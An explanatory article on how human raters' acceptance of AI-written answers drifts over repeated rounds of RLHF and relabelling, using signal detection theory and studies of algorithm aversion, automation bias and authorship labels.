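# How human raters' trust in AI-written answers changes over repeated rounds of feedback

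## What raters do in each round and what it means to trust an answer too much or too little

Companies train large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly on people's judgements of what the models write. These people, called raters or annotators, read a model's answers and pick the ones they think are better. Their choices help train the next version of the model, which writes new answers for the raters to judge. Each pass through this cycle is a round.

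A rater can mistakenly accept a bad answer or reject a good one, and the next model learns from these mistakes as well as from the correct judgments. The balance between the two errors may shift over the rounds. Later models can handle harder subjects, and a rater who easily found faults in an early model's answers may be unable to follow a later model's. Whether that rater then becomes too strict or too lenient is an open question, partly because those terms are hard to define.

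### How a verdict gets into the model

A language model begins with pre-training, in which it learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes the resulting model as a document generator, which continues a text but is not yet an assistant that answers questions. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training.

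Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts with example answers, often written by people, and adjusts the model to make those answers more likely. The model learns the expected form of an answer, but it also learns to imitate any mistakes in the examples. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes post-training as highly labour-intensive, though less so as developers turn to synthetic data, which is training material generated by AI.

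The rater then gives a verdict, which in a preference comparison means choosing the better of two answers to the same prompt. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes what usually follows. Developers use the pooled choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores any answer by how well it should please the raters. They then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A common shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the choices, making each chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

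A rater's verdict can also change the examples a model is trained on, which is called relabelling. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025), raters compared an existing answer in the fine-tuning dataset with a proposal, an AI-written answer to the same prompt. If the rater prefers the proposal, it can replace the existing answer. The developer then trains the pre-trained model again on the revised dataset, so the verdict affects the new model only through the dataset. In preference training, each round continues from the previous round's model, so the model can carry its old errors forward.

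Some raters are AI models. In the lecture slides *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods*, Lambert describes AI feedback as the default by now, at under a cent per prompt compared with $1 to $10 or more for a human preference, but adds that leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Lambert (2025) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown. Some recent work sends the hard items to people and most of the rest to AI. Where developers do this, the remaining human raters get the answers that are hardest to judge.

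### One prompt over two rounds

One prompt in Ye and colleagues' experiment asked for an explanation of "random forest", a machine learning technique. The human writer, under time pressure, described "a forest, usually in nature, that is not accounted for with maps". The model's proposal described a machine learning method that makes predictions with multiple decision trees. A rater chose the model's proposal, which improved the dataset.

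Suppose that in a second round for the same prompt, the retrained model proposes a longer answer to replace the AI-written one from round one. The new answer wrongly says that the algorithm builds its trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. That describes boosting, a different technique. In a random forest, each tree learns separately from a random sample of the data, and the forest averages the trees' predictions or takes a vote. To a rater with only a minute and no training in statistics, the longer answer looks more informative than the short, plain one, but accepting it would put an error back into an entry that round one had corrected. If the longer answer had been correct and the rater had rejected it because it was hard to follow, the dataset would have missed an improvement.

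Under preference training, the rater would instead compare two answers from the current model, and the choice would also affect answers to other prompts because training adjusts the whole model. A rater who picks the boosting paragraph because it seems detailed may be teaching the model to make other answers seem detailed.

### What counts as too much or too little

Accepting an incorrect AI answer is a false acceptance, and rejecting a correct one is a false rejection. Over-acceptance and under-acceptance are a rater's tendencies, over many verdicts, to accept more or fewer AI answers than their quality and the consequences of error justify.

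The definition of too much or too little trust should account for the harm each error does, because the two are seldom equally harmful. Let *p* be the probability that a proposal is better than the existing answer, *g* the gain from a good replacement and *h* the harm from a bad one. Accepting the proposal is better on average when *p* × *g* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *h*, or equivalently when *p* is above *h* / (*g* + *h*). If gain and harm are equal, this threshold is 50%. In a dataset of medical answers, a bad replacement might do nine times as much harm as a good one does good, which would raise the threshold to 90%. A rater would then be right to reject a proposal with an 80% chance of being better.

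The share of proposals that a rater accepts does not show on its own whether the rater trusts them too much or too little. Suppose 60 of 100 proposals are better than what they would replace, and a rater accepts 45 of those and 15 of the worse ones. The rater has accepted the right number but made 30 errors, rejecting 15 better proposals and accepting 15 worse ones. If both kinds of error are equally bad, this rater has no general lean towards yes or no but has limited discernment, the ability to tell good answers from bad. Signal detection theory, a statistical treatment of such judgements, measures readiness to accept and discernment separately.

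Research on AI advice often uses narrower terms. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on human decisions with AI help, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. By these definitions, the rater in the example does both at once. In preference training, when both answers come from AI and the rater has to choose one, the rater always picks an AI answer, so there is no acceptance rate to measure. Misplaced trust then shows up as a preference for an impressive wrong answer over a plainer right one.

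### Trust and reliance

Researchers who study how people use machines distinguish trust from reliance, mostly following a 2004 definition by Lee and See. Trust is a person's attitude towards a system under uncertainty, and reliance is what the person does with it. A rater who accepts an answer is relying on it, though people often call this trust. The two can change independently. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites experimental evidence that the complexity of a task changes how much people rely on an AI system without changing how much they trust it. It also warns that lowering people's trust may lead them to avoid a system altogether, without making them better at judging when to use it.

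In think-aloud sessions and interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students had little trust in AI but relied on it heavily. One called it "terrible at math", and another comment was that it was the only option at two in the morning. The students had high trust in human experts but relied on them little because of the social barriers to asking. They were not paid raters, and the study did not follow them over rounds of training, so it does not estimate how often raters' trust and reliance differ. But a rater who must give a verdict before the time runs out may accept an answer without believing it, and another may believe an answer but mark it down because the instructions penalise length.

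Developers collect raters' verdicts, which record behaviour rather than attitudes. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) makes a similar point about records of chatbot conversations, which preserve what users write next but leave their private beliefs largely unobserved. A questionnaire would measure attitudes, but Raees and Papangelis conclude that measures of trust are a poor guide to whether people rely on AI appropriately. The verdicts directly affect the next model, while attitudes matter as a possible cause of those verdicts.

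### The answer and the assistant

It can also be unclear what a rater trusts, because some raters work with an AI assistant that searches for evidence or criticises the answer. They can trust the assistant, the answer, both or neither.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, ran experiments at Google DeepMind in which trusting an assistant too much is easy to tell apart from trusting it too little. Raters judged whether sentences from Gemini, Google's language model, were factually accurate. Some worked alone, and others had help from a separate fact-checking model, which could show search results, quoted evidence, its reasoning, its verdict and its confidence, in various combinations. Unaided raters were right 75.1% of the time and the fact-checking model 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the model had least confidence, it was right on only 60.5%, while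 the majority vote of the human raters was right on 71.3%. Following the model was therefore a good policy overall but a bad one for those sentences. Raters relied on the model too much when it displayed its explanation, confidence and verdict, but not when it showed only search results and evidence.

Trusting the assistant too much can lead a rater to trust the answer too little or too much. A rater who defers to the assistant will reject an accurate Gemini sentence if the assistant marks it inaccurate, and accept a false one if the assistant approves it. We therefore can't tell whether raters accepted bad answers just from the finding that they "over-rely on AI". Much of the research on advice concerns people who make decisions with an AI system's recommendation at hand, which is at least as similar to a rater using an assistant as to a rater judging an answer.

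### Three sources of drift

Drift is a change from one round to the next in the share of AI answers that raters accept. It can happen because the same raters change, because different people do the rating, or because the answers are different.

Individual raters may become quicker, more tired, more skilled or more suspicious. Jain and colleagues ran several waves of experiments and found that raters became skilled enough with practice that evidence from the assistant no longer helped, and the more leading forms of help did harm. Lambert's textbook lists it as an open question whether repeated labelling also shifts what a rater prefers.

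Replacing some raters between rounds could change the overall acceptance rate even if no individual rater had changed. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared two human annotators on 50 pairs of answers for each of two tasks. The two agreed on 80% of the pairs when judging helpfulness but only 60% when judging summaries, where choosing at random would give about half. Both annotators had helped write the paper and worked from the same instructions, so hired strangers might well differ more. Giving some of the work to an AI judge could also change the acceptance rate. Outsiders can seldom check for these effects. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers in which most methods sections gave no figures for agreement between raters.

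The answers are the remaining source, and their effect is hard to isolate, as the human part of Ye and colleagues' study shows. It is one of the few experiments to run the feedback loop more than once with people. Online workers wrote answers to 1,000 instructions, and workers then compared those answers with the model's proposals over two rounds, with 30 seconds to a minute for each comparison. In both rounds they chose the proposal with at least moderate confidence more than 20% of the time, but they chose it less often in the second. Ye and colleagues suggest that the proposals may have become too complex for hurried raters to judge with confidence, or may not have been consistently better than the human answers.

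The design allows other explanations for a fall in acceptance. Ye and colleagues replaced at most a tenth of the answers in each round, starting with those where the rater was surest that the proposal was better. By round two, the human answers that had lost most clearly were gone, so the proposals were compared with stronger answers. Acceptance could fall for that reason even if the raters and the quality of the proposals stayed the same. A change of raters could also lower the rate. At 50 questions per worker, 1,000 comparisons need only about twenty people, so unless the same twenty came back, a few strict newcomers would be enough.

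### Two opposed predictions

Research on algorithm aversion suggests that raters will become too strict. People often prefer human judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm does better, especially after they have seen it fail. If answers that are hard to follow provoke the same reluctance, raters will keep preferring familiar human answers even as the model's answers become better, and false rejections will increase.

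Research on automation suggests that raters may wrongly accept a larger share of bad answers as bad answers become rarer. Operators of machines that are usually right tend to check them less (complacency) and may follow the machine's output instead of checking for themselves (automation bias). Similarly, a rater who has found forty good answers in a row may read the next one less carefully.

A rising acceptance rate could reflect complacency, or raters could have correctly noticed that the answers are better. A falling rate, as in Ye and colleagues' second round, could reflect aversion or a weak batch of proposals. To tell which, a researcher needs trusted verdicts on the same answers, called gold labels, to count whether raters are wrongly accepting more answers or wrongly rejecting more. Both errors could increase together if raters skim answers that look routine and are reluctant to accept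 ones that look strange.

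## How to tell a change in trust from a change in the answers

With gold labels for a sample of proposals, a researcher can break a rater's acceptance rate into three numbers. Let *q* be the share of proposals that deserve acceptance, *H* the share of those that the rater accepts, and *F* the share of the undeserving ones that the rater accepts anyway. *F* is then the rate of false acceptance and 1 − *H* the rate of false rejection. The overall acceptance rate *A* is

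*A* = *qH* + (1 − *q*)*F*

A drop in the acceptance rate doesn't by itself show whether the answers got worse or the rater became stricter. Suppose that in round one 60% of the answers deserve acceptance, and the rater accepts 80% of those and 20% of the rest. The acceptance rate is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56%. In round two it falls to 44%. This would happen if only 40% of the answers deserved acceptance and the rater judged exactly as before. Almost the same drop would happen if the answers were as good as before but the rater had become stricter, accepting 66% of the good ones and 10% of the bad.

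The acceptance rate can also stay nearly steady while the rater makes many more mistakes. If the proposals become harder to judge, so that the rater accepts 60% of the good ones and 40% of the bad, the acceptance rate falls only from 56% to 52%, but the share of wrong verdicts doubles from 20% to 40%.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. The cadets then saw a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. They did so little more than half as often as 702 members of the public of similar age and education. But the cadets had less reason to switch, because they had got 77% right in the practice round, against 52% for the public, which is about what guessing would give. Switching less often therefore did not necessarily mean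 that they trusted the advice less. For this reason, Kahn and colleagues also sorted the decisions by whether the advice was correct, and concluded that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. The study was a single session, with no feedback into any model.

### Discernment and threshold

Signal detection theory assumes that each answer gives the rater an overall impression of quality. Good answers tend to make a better impression than bad ones, but the two groups overlap. The rater accepts any answer whose impression is above a threshold. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains, *d′* is the distance between the two groups of impressions, in units of their spread, and *c* is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Both follow from *H* and *F*:

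*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.8) is 0.84 and *z*(0.2) is −0.84. A *d′* of zero means the rater accepts good and bad answers equally often. The rater is strict if *c* is positive and lenient if it is negative.

| Situation | *q* | *H* | *F* | *A* | *d′* | *c* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
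| Round one | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| Weaker answers, same rater | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| Same answers, stricter rater | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 1.69 | 0.43 |
| Answers harder to judge | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.00 |

A rater who has become stricter can still tell good answers from bad as well as before, but has a higher threshold for trusting an answer. If the answers have instead become harder to judge, the rater's threshold stays the same, but the rater becomes much worse at telling good answers from bad.

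But discernment also depends on the answers, so a fall in *d′* could mean that the rater is tired or that the model's mistakes have become harder to spot. A researcher could check by including some of the same earlier answers in every round. If the rater still judges those as well as before, the new answers are the more likely cause.

### How strict a rater should be

The ideal threshold depends on how good the proposals generally are and how much harm each error does. Signal detection theory states it as a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more likely a given impression is to come from a good answer than from a bad one. The rater should accept when

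likelihood ratio > ((1 − *q*) / *q*) × (cost of false acceptance / cost of false rejection)

This is the earlier rule about the probability that a proposal is better, restated in odds. Before the rater reads a proposal, the odds that it is good are *q* / (1 − *q*), and reading it multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies a version of the rule to people checking AI-assisted work. It treats over-reliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one too strict.

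If both errors are equally bad and 60% of answers are good, the rater should accept at any ratio above 0.67. If 80% are good, the cut-off drops to 0.25. For a rater with the round-one discernment of 1.68, the ideal acceptance rate then rises from 63% to 86%, and the ideal *F*, the share of bad answers accepted, rises from 27% to 49%. This rater might well look complacent for accepting half of all bad answers, even though the number accepted per 100 answers falls slightly, from 11 to 10, because bad answers are now half as common. The number of good answers rejected falls from 8 to 4.

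When answers improve, a rater should accept more of them, and even accepting a larger share of the bad ones does not prove complacency. Better evidence would be that the rater has become worse at telling good answers from bad ones in comparable sets, or has lowered the threshold for acceptance more than the improvement justifies.

The relative harm of false acceptances and false rejections matters just as much. The stricter rater in the table is too strict if both errors do equal harm, but the same verdicts would be close to ideal if a false acceptance did about three times as much harm as a false rejection.

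### What the usual measures of reliance miss

Research on AI advice mostly uses simpler measures. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they changed their decision after seeing its advice. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right.

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed two measures of reliance that account for whether the AI's answer was right. A participant answers alone, sees the AI's answer and then answers again. Among cases where the participant was wrong at first and the AI was right, relative AI reliance is the share in which the participant switches to the AI's answer. Among cases where the participant was right at first and the AI was wrong, relative self-reliance is the share in which the participant keeps the original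 answer. A participant who always chose correctly between the two answers would score 100% on both. The measures leave out cases where the participant and the AI agreed from the start, because keeping the same answer then doesn't show whose judgement the participant relied on.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 199 people, who each judged in one session whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Among those who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. The researchers interpret the high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. That is doubtful, because these participants accepted 30% of right advice and 28% of wrong advice, so they barely distinguished between the two and were mostly reluctant to change their minds.

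Other participants saw explanations that highlighted the words behind the AI's verdict. Their relative AI reliance was higher than the first group's, at 38.9%, and their relative self-reliance, at 69.5%, was not significantly different. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the explanations reduced under-reliance without simply making people follow the AI more. The gap between accepting right and wrong advice widened from about 2 points to 8, but each of the four reliance figures has a standard error of about 3 points, so the widening may be chance.

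In two other studies, people seem to have accepted advice more readily rather than become better at judging it. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples increased relative AI reliance but reduced relative self-reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 points, but their effect on whether people followed the advice was not measurably different for right and wrong advice. If most advice is right, following more of it improves the average even when people are no better at spotting bad advice. Trust seems to work similarly. Participants in the hotel-review experiment who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong.

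Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They argue that defining appropriate reliance as following right advice and rejecting wrong advice leads to contradictions. In several experiments, people with AI help did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they followed its advice too little. Yet most of their losses came from accepting wrong advice, which the usual definition counts as following it too much.

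Guo and colleagues look at cases where a person and the AI disagree, and compare how often the person follows the AI with how often an ideal decision-maker would, given the same information. They then split the payoff the person loses relative to that ideal into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong items. Because both are measured in payoff, a departure from the ideal rate adds little loss when the person and the AI are about equally likely to be right.

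These measures are all hard to apply to raters because a rater seldom writes an answer before seeing the model's, and asking for one would change the task. Schemmer and colleagues suggest that answering first may have anchored their participants to their own view, which could explain why they took so little advice. Relative reliance also leaves out cases where the rater and the model initially agree, so it misses raters who readily accept a wrong answer because they already believed it.

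### When the advice gets worse

Most studies in Raees and Papangelis's review also measured reliance as if it were fixed, and the review describes the development of reliance over time as under-explored. *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) reports an experiment that did follow it. The 131 participants sorted images into two categories, first alone and then in a second session with advice they believed came from an AI system. Some sorted abstract shapes by rules they had to work out from examples, and others separated real photographs from AI-generated pictures.

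The researchers had made up the advice to control its accuracy. It was right about 90% of the time for the first three blocks of 24 images, then 75%, 60% and 45% in the next three, and 90% again in the last three. Participants rated their trust and distrust five times during the study. Before it started, the researchers warned some participants to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the advice. They told the rest only that the AI was generally very good but could make errors.

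Peters and Scharlau analysed the results with a Bayesian version of signal detection theory. It gives a range of plausible values for each person's *d′* and *c* instead of a single figure, and uses data from the whole group to inform each person's estimates. This helps when data are sparse, as they were for wrong advice, which was much rarer than right advice. Their *d′* measures how well people sorted the images, so it does not directly show how well they told good advice from bad. Comparing the sessions shows how advice affected their sorting, with an average *d′* of 0.95 without advice and 1.83 with it. Average *d′* was 2.46 on images with right advice and only 0.28 on those with wrong advice.

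As the advice got worse, *d′* dropped from about 2.0 to between 1.3 and 1.4, then returned to 2.0 when the advice recovered. Reported trust fell and distrust rose, but only after accuracy had dropped below 75%, and neither recovered. (The paper's abstract says that trust rose, but its results, its conclusion and a summary by TRR 318, the project's research centre, say that it fell.) Peters and Scharlau infer from the recovery in performance that people kept using the advice much as before. A questionnaire alone would have suggested lasting damage to people's reliance on the AI. In a separate study, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the AI's advice.

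Splitting acceptance by whether the advice was right or wrong works well on these data. Over the second session, participants' answers matched 85.5% of the right advice and 45.2% of the wrong advice. About 80% of the advice was right, which gives the observed acceptance rate of 77.3%. If those two rates had stayed constant, acceptance would still have dropped from 81% in the opening blocks to 69% in the bad blocks, because more of the advice was wrong.

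Participants matched 45% of the wrong advice, which looks like over-reliance, though some of those matches must be their own mistakes. They got 79.3% of the images right and would have got 79.7% by following every piece of advice, so their selectiveness gained them nothing over the session as a whole. If we treat each match as an acceptance, their *d′* for telling right advice from wrong was about 1.2. At that level of discernment, and if accepting wrong advice is as bad as rejecting right advice, the best single threshold for the session would have been more lenient than theirs. In the worst block, where most advice was wrong, they should have been much stricter, but nobody had told them that the quality was changing.

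The warning did not help. Compared with working alone, warned participants improved their *d′* by 0.85 and unwarned participants by 0.89. Warned participants accepted 44% of wrong advice and 85% of right advice, versus 46% and 86% for unwarned participants. The warned group benefited slightly less from right advice, and the groups did not clearly differ on wrong advice. The warning appeared only once, before the task. Peters and Scharlau mention another study in which a disclaimer shown throughout reduced over-reliance.

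A warning about AI error may affect people's later work without the AI more than their work with it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified patterns of light and dark cells with a simulated AI that was consistently wrong about one type. On that type, warned participants made errors 32% of the time and unwarned ones 35%. When they later worked without the AI, the rates were 15% for warned participants and 24% for unwarned ones. The warning seems to have made people less likely to adopt the AI's mistake as their own.

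Peters and Scharlau's experiment applies only partly to repeated rounds of feedback, because the advice changed within one session and no model was trained on anyone's verdicts. The advice also got worse before recovering, whereas raters would normally expect the answers to improve over successive rounds.

### Hard answers and paired answers

All these calculations need gold labels, which are hardest to get for the answers where raters most need checking. Jain and colleagues had raters judge single sentences instead of whole answers because good gold labels were easier to collect that way. But even those labels came from high-quality human raters, and on a difficult enough answer, the people who supply the gold labels may make the same mistakes as the people they are checking.

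Errors in the gold labels also distort the estimates. The rater from round one has a true *d′* of 1.68, but if a random 10% of the gold labels are wrong, the measured *d′* falls to about 1.27 although the rater has not changed. If gold labels get less reliable as answers get more sophisticated, researchers could mistake the lower *d′* for a decline in the raters.

Bad answers also become rarer as the model improves, which makes the rate of false acceptance harder to estimate. If 10 out of 100 checked answers are bad and the rater accepts two of those 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%. If the rater accepts none, *z*(*F*) is infinite and *d′* has no finite value. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends the usual remedy of adding 0.5 to the count of acceptances and 1 to the number of items, so that 0 out of 10 becomes 0.5 out of 11. Developers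 can also plant errors to get more answers that are known to be bad.

A preference comparison needs a different model. The rater forms an impression of each answer and picks the one that makes the better impression, so neither answer has to pass a threshold. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), where people and AI models tried to tell human-written responses from AI-written ones, *c* instead measured a lean towards one of the two positions.

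Comparisons are also easier than single verdicts. A rater with a *d′* of 1.68 and no bias, judging equal numbers of good and bad answers one at a time, is right 80% of the time. Given one good and one bad answer side by side, the same rater picks the good one 88% of the time. A developer who switched from single verdicts to comparisons would therefore see accuracy rise even if the raters had not improved.

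Relabelling is also a comparison, but a rater's tendency to favour the existing answer still means something like strictness, and researchers can track it from round to round. When both answers are new, the rater may instead favour some feature, such as length or a confident tone. To detect this, researchers need pairs in which the longer or more confident answer is known to be worse.

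## Why people reject good machine answers

A rater who rejects a good AI answer may distrust machines or may not see that the answer is good. The rejection looks the same in either case. Hiding who wrote the answer could help with distrust, but it would do nothing for a rater who cannot judge the answer.

### Losing confidence after an error

The best-known evidence of distrust comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five experiments with nearly 2,400 people in all. In three, participants used application details to predict how well real MBA students had done. In the other two, they predicted how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data.

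In four of the experiments, one group first saw the model's predictions beside the true results, another saw a human's predictions beside them, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. In the remaining experiment, everyone saw both. Participants then chose whether the model's or the human's future predictions would decide their bonus. The human was usually the participant, but in one experiment it was another person. The first experiment paid $1 for each of ten predictions that came within five percentiles of the truth.

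The model was the better choice every time. Human predictions had 15% to 29% more error for the students and almost twice as much for the states. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Of the 741 people who saw both sets of predictions, 610 saw the model do better. Even these 610 chose it less often than people who knew nothing about its past performance, although in one of the four comparisons the difference could have been due to chance.

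Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. In all four experiments that tested this, seeing the model's results lowered confidence in the model, but seeing the human's results lowered confidence in the human in only one, although the human errors were larger. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. People's average confidence in themselves was 2.70 if they had seen no results and 2.47 if they had seen only their own.

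However, people started with higher expectations of the model than of themselves. In the larger airline experiment, those who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to rank 17. The true figures were 6 and 2. Those who had seen results expected about half as many, 15 for the model and 8 for themselves, so part of the lost confidence looks like a correction of expectations that were too high. That doesn't fully explain the choices, because people still expected the model to do better. Among those who thought the model more likely than themselves to be exactly right, 63% of those who had not seen it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

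A language model's fluent writing may give a new rater similarly high expectations, so its first obvious mistake could reduce trust more than a human writer's would. But Dietvorst's participants had to commit to one forecaster before seeing its next predictions. Raters read each answer before deciding, so they can distrust a model in general and still accept a particular answer.

### When people prefer the algorithm

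*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found instead that people preferred advice from an algorithm to advice from other people. In one experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds and could then revise their guess. The researchers told some participants that the estimate came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. It was the average guess of 415 earlier participants, and it was one pound off the true weight.

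Logg and colleagues measured how far each person moved towards the advice. Someone who guessed 143 pounds, saw advice of 163 and changed to 152 moved 9 of the 20 pounds, a weight on advice of 0.45. The average weight was 0.45 when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labelled as human. Similar gaps appeared when people predicted the chart positions of songs and whether one stranger would find another attractive. The team also asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average these researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

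Much of the apparent conflict between Logg's and Dietvorst's findings depends on whether participants had seen the algorithm make a mistake before they chose. Logg's participants had not, and neither had Dietvorst's control groups, who also chose the algorithm at least as often as the human.

Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing anyone a track record, 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, but only 66% chose it over their own. People were about equally confident in the algorithm in both cases, but they were more confident in themselves than in a stranger. Similarly, in one of Dietvorst's experiments, people were less likely to choose the model when a looser payment rule made success easier, because they had more confidence in their own predictions and no less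 in the model's.

The type of task explains less about why people reject machine answers than one might expect. Logg and colleagues cite earlier work in which people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to a computer's, but their own participants favoured the algorithm even when predicting romantic attraction. This may be partly because they were predicting someone else's taste rather than choosing something for themselves.

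Expertise made a clearer difference. When 70 national security professionals made forecasts, they gave little weight to advice, whether it came from an algorithm or from other people. Those given the algorithm's advice were less accurate than lay people given the same advice. Developers who hire specialists to judge difficult answers could therefore see more rejections for reasons unrelated to AI.

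People can also prefer an algorithm's advice and still use too little of it. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues gave some people an algorithm's estimate based on 314 earlier participants and gave others the guess of one participant picked at random. People moved 34% of the way towards the algorithm's estimate and 24% of the way towards the single guess. To be as accurate as possible, they should have moved all the way to the algorithm's estimate and halfway to the single guess, so they under-used the algorithm by more.

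### Being allowed to change the output

People are more willing to use an algorithm when they can adjust its output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 288 people to predict students' percentiles on a mathematics test and told them that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. The share was 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 predictions.

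People who could adjust each of the model's predictions by up to 10 percentiles changed them by less than 5 on average. People who could adjust the predictions also predicted more accurately than those who couldn't, mainly because more of them used the model. In later experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues found that the amount of adjustment allowed did not affect people's willingness to use the model, and that people who could adjust it did not lose confidence in it after it made mistakes.

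One explanation is that people dislike handing over a decision to anyone. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) describes work by Ivanova-Stenzel in which participants underused both human and AI agents, even when the agents demonstrably outperformed them.

In a preference comparison, the rater has to choose an answer as it stands. A relabelling tool that let raters edit a proposal before accepting it would probably raise acceptance, but it might not help them tell good proposals from bad ones. In Dietvorst's experiments, the model forecast better than people did, so anything that made people use it more also made them more accurate. If the proposals are weak, the sense of control that editing gives raters could lead them to accept more bad ones.

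### The same text under a different label

Experiments on AI-written text can isolate the effect of stated authorship by changing only the label. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) paid online workers to choose between human and AI versions of rephrased encyclopedia entries, news summaries and persuasive paragraphs. The texts had no labels, correct labels or swapped labels. *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) used the same three conditions with 556 people, who chose which of two passages better matched a given literary style. One passage was by the French writer Raymond Queneau, in translation, and the other was by the language model GPT-4.

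| Task | Study | AI text chosen, no labels | AI text chosen, correct labels | AI text chosen, swapped labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rephrasing | Zhu and colleagues | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% |
| Summaries | Zhu and colleagues | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% |
| Persuasion | Zhu and colleagues | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% |
| Literary style | Haverals and Martin | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |

Without labels, people liked the AI text at least as much as the human text in every task. Swapping the labels moved their choices by 32 to 37 percentage points in Zhu's experiment and by about 14 in Haverals and Martin's. Even the 14-point shift may partly reflect Queneau's prestige, because the human label named him. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with neutral labels and found a similar effect, but only with AI judges. Those judges, 13 language models, were also more sensitive to the original labels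 than people were, and swapping them moved the models' choices by 34 points. A developer who uses AI judges therefore has reason to hide the author from them as well.

Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, found no aversion to AI answers when people judged whether answers were correct. Each of 349 UK participants saw five answers to multiple-choice economics questions, three right and two wrong, and earned 50 pence for each correct judgement. Some read that economists had supplied the answers, some read that AI chatbots had, and the rest read nothing about the source. People accepted the economists' and the chatbots' answers about equally often. But the experiment was small, and Antoniou estimates that it had about a 52% chance of detecting a small-to-moderate effect. On the questions that called for judgement, the results do not rule out a human advantage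 of up to about 9 percentage points.

Antoniou's theoretical model suggests when a label should matter. The rater's estimate of an answer's quality combines what the rater expects from its author with what the answer itself shows. The advantage of a human label is then

advantage = *w* × (expected human quality − expected AI quality) + extra dislike of AI

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes easier to judge. If AI answers become harder to judge over the rounds, raters who know who wrote them should rely more on their opinion of AI. Raters with a low opinion of AI would then reject more good answers, and those with a high opinion would accept more bad ones. Antoniou's data do not confirm this, because the human advantage was not clearly larger on the questions that required judgement.

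Opposite reactions to AI work can also cancel out in an average. Irlenbusch describes auctions in which people paid nearly the same on average for human and AI art. Those who liked technology paid extra for a work when they knew AI had made it, while those hostile to AI more strongly preferred human work.

### Did the West Point cadets distrust the AI?

Kahn and colleagues' comparison of West Point cadets with the public seems to show widespread algorithm aversion. On the easier aircraft images, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the researchers counted every rejection of correct AI advice as algorithm aversion and every switch to incorrect advice as automation bias. Algorithm aversion was 44.4% for the cadets and 45.1% for the public, and automation bias was 3.9% and 9.0%.

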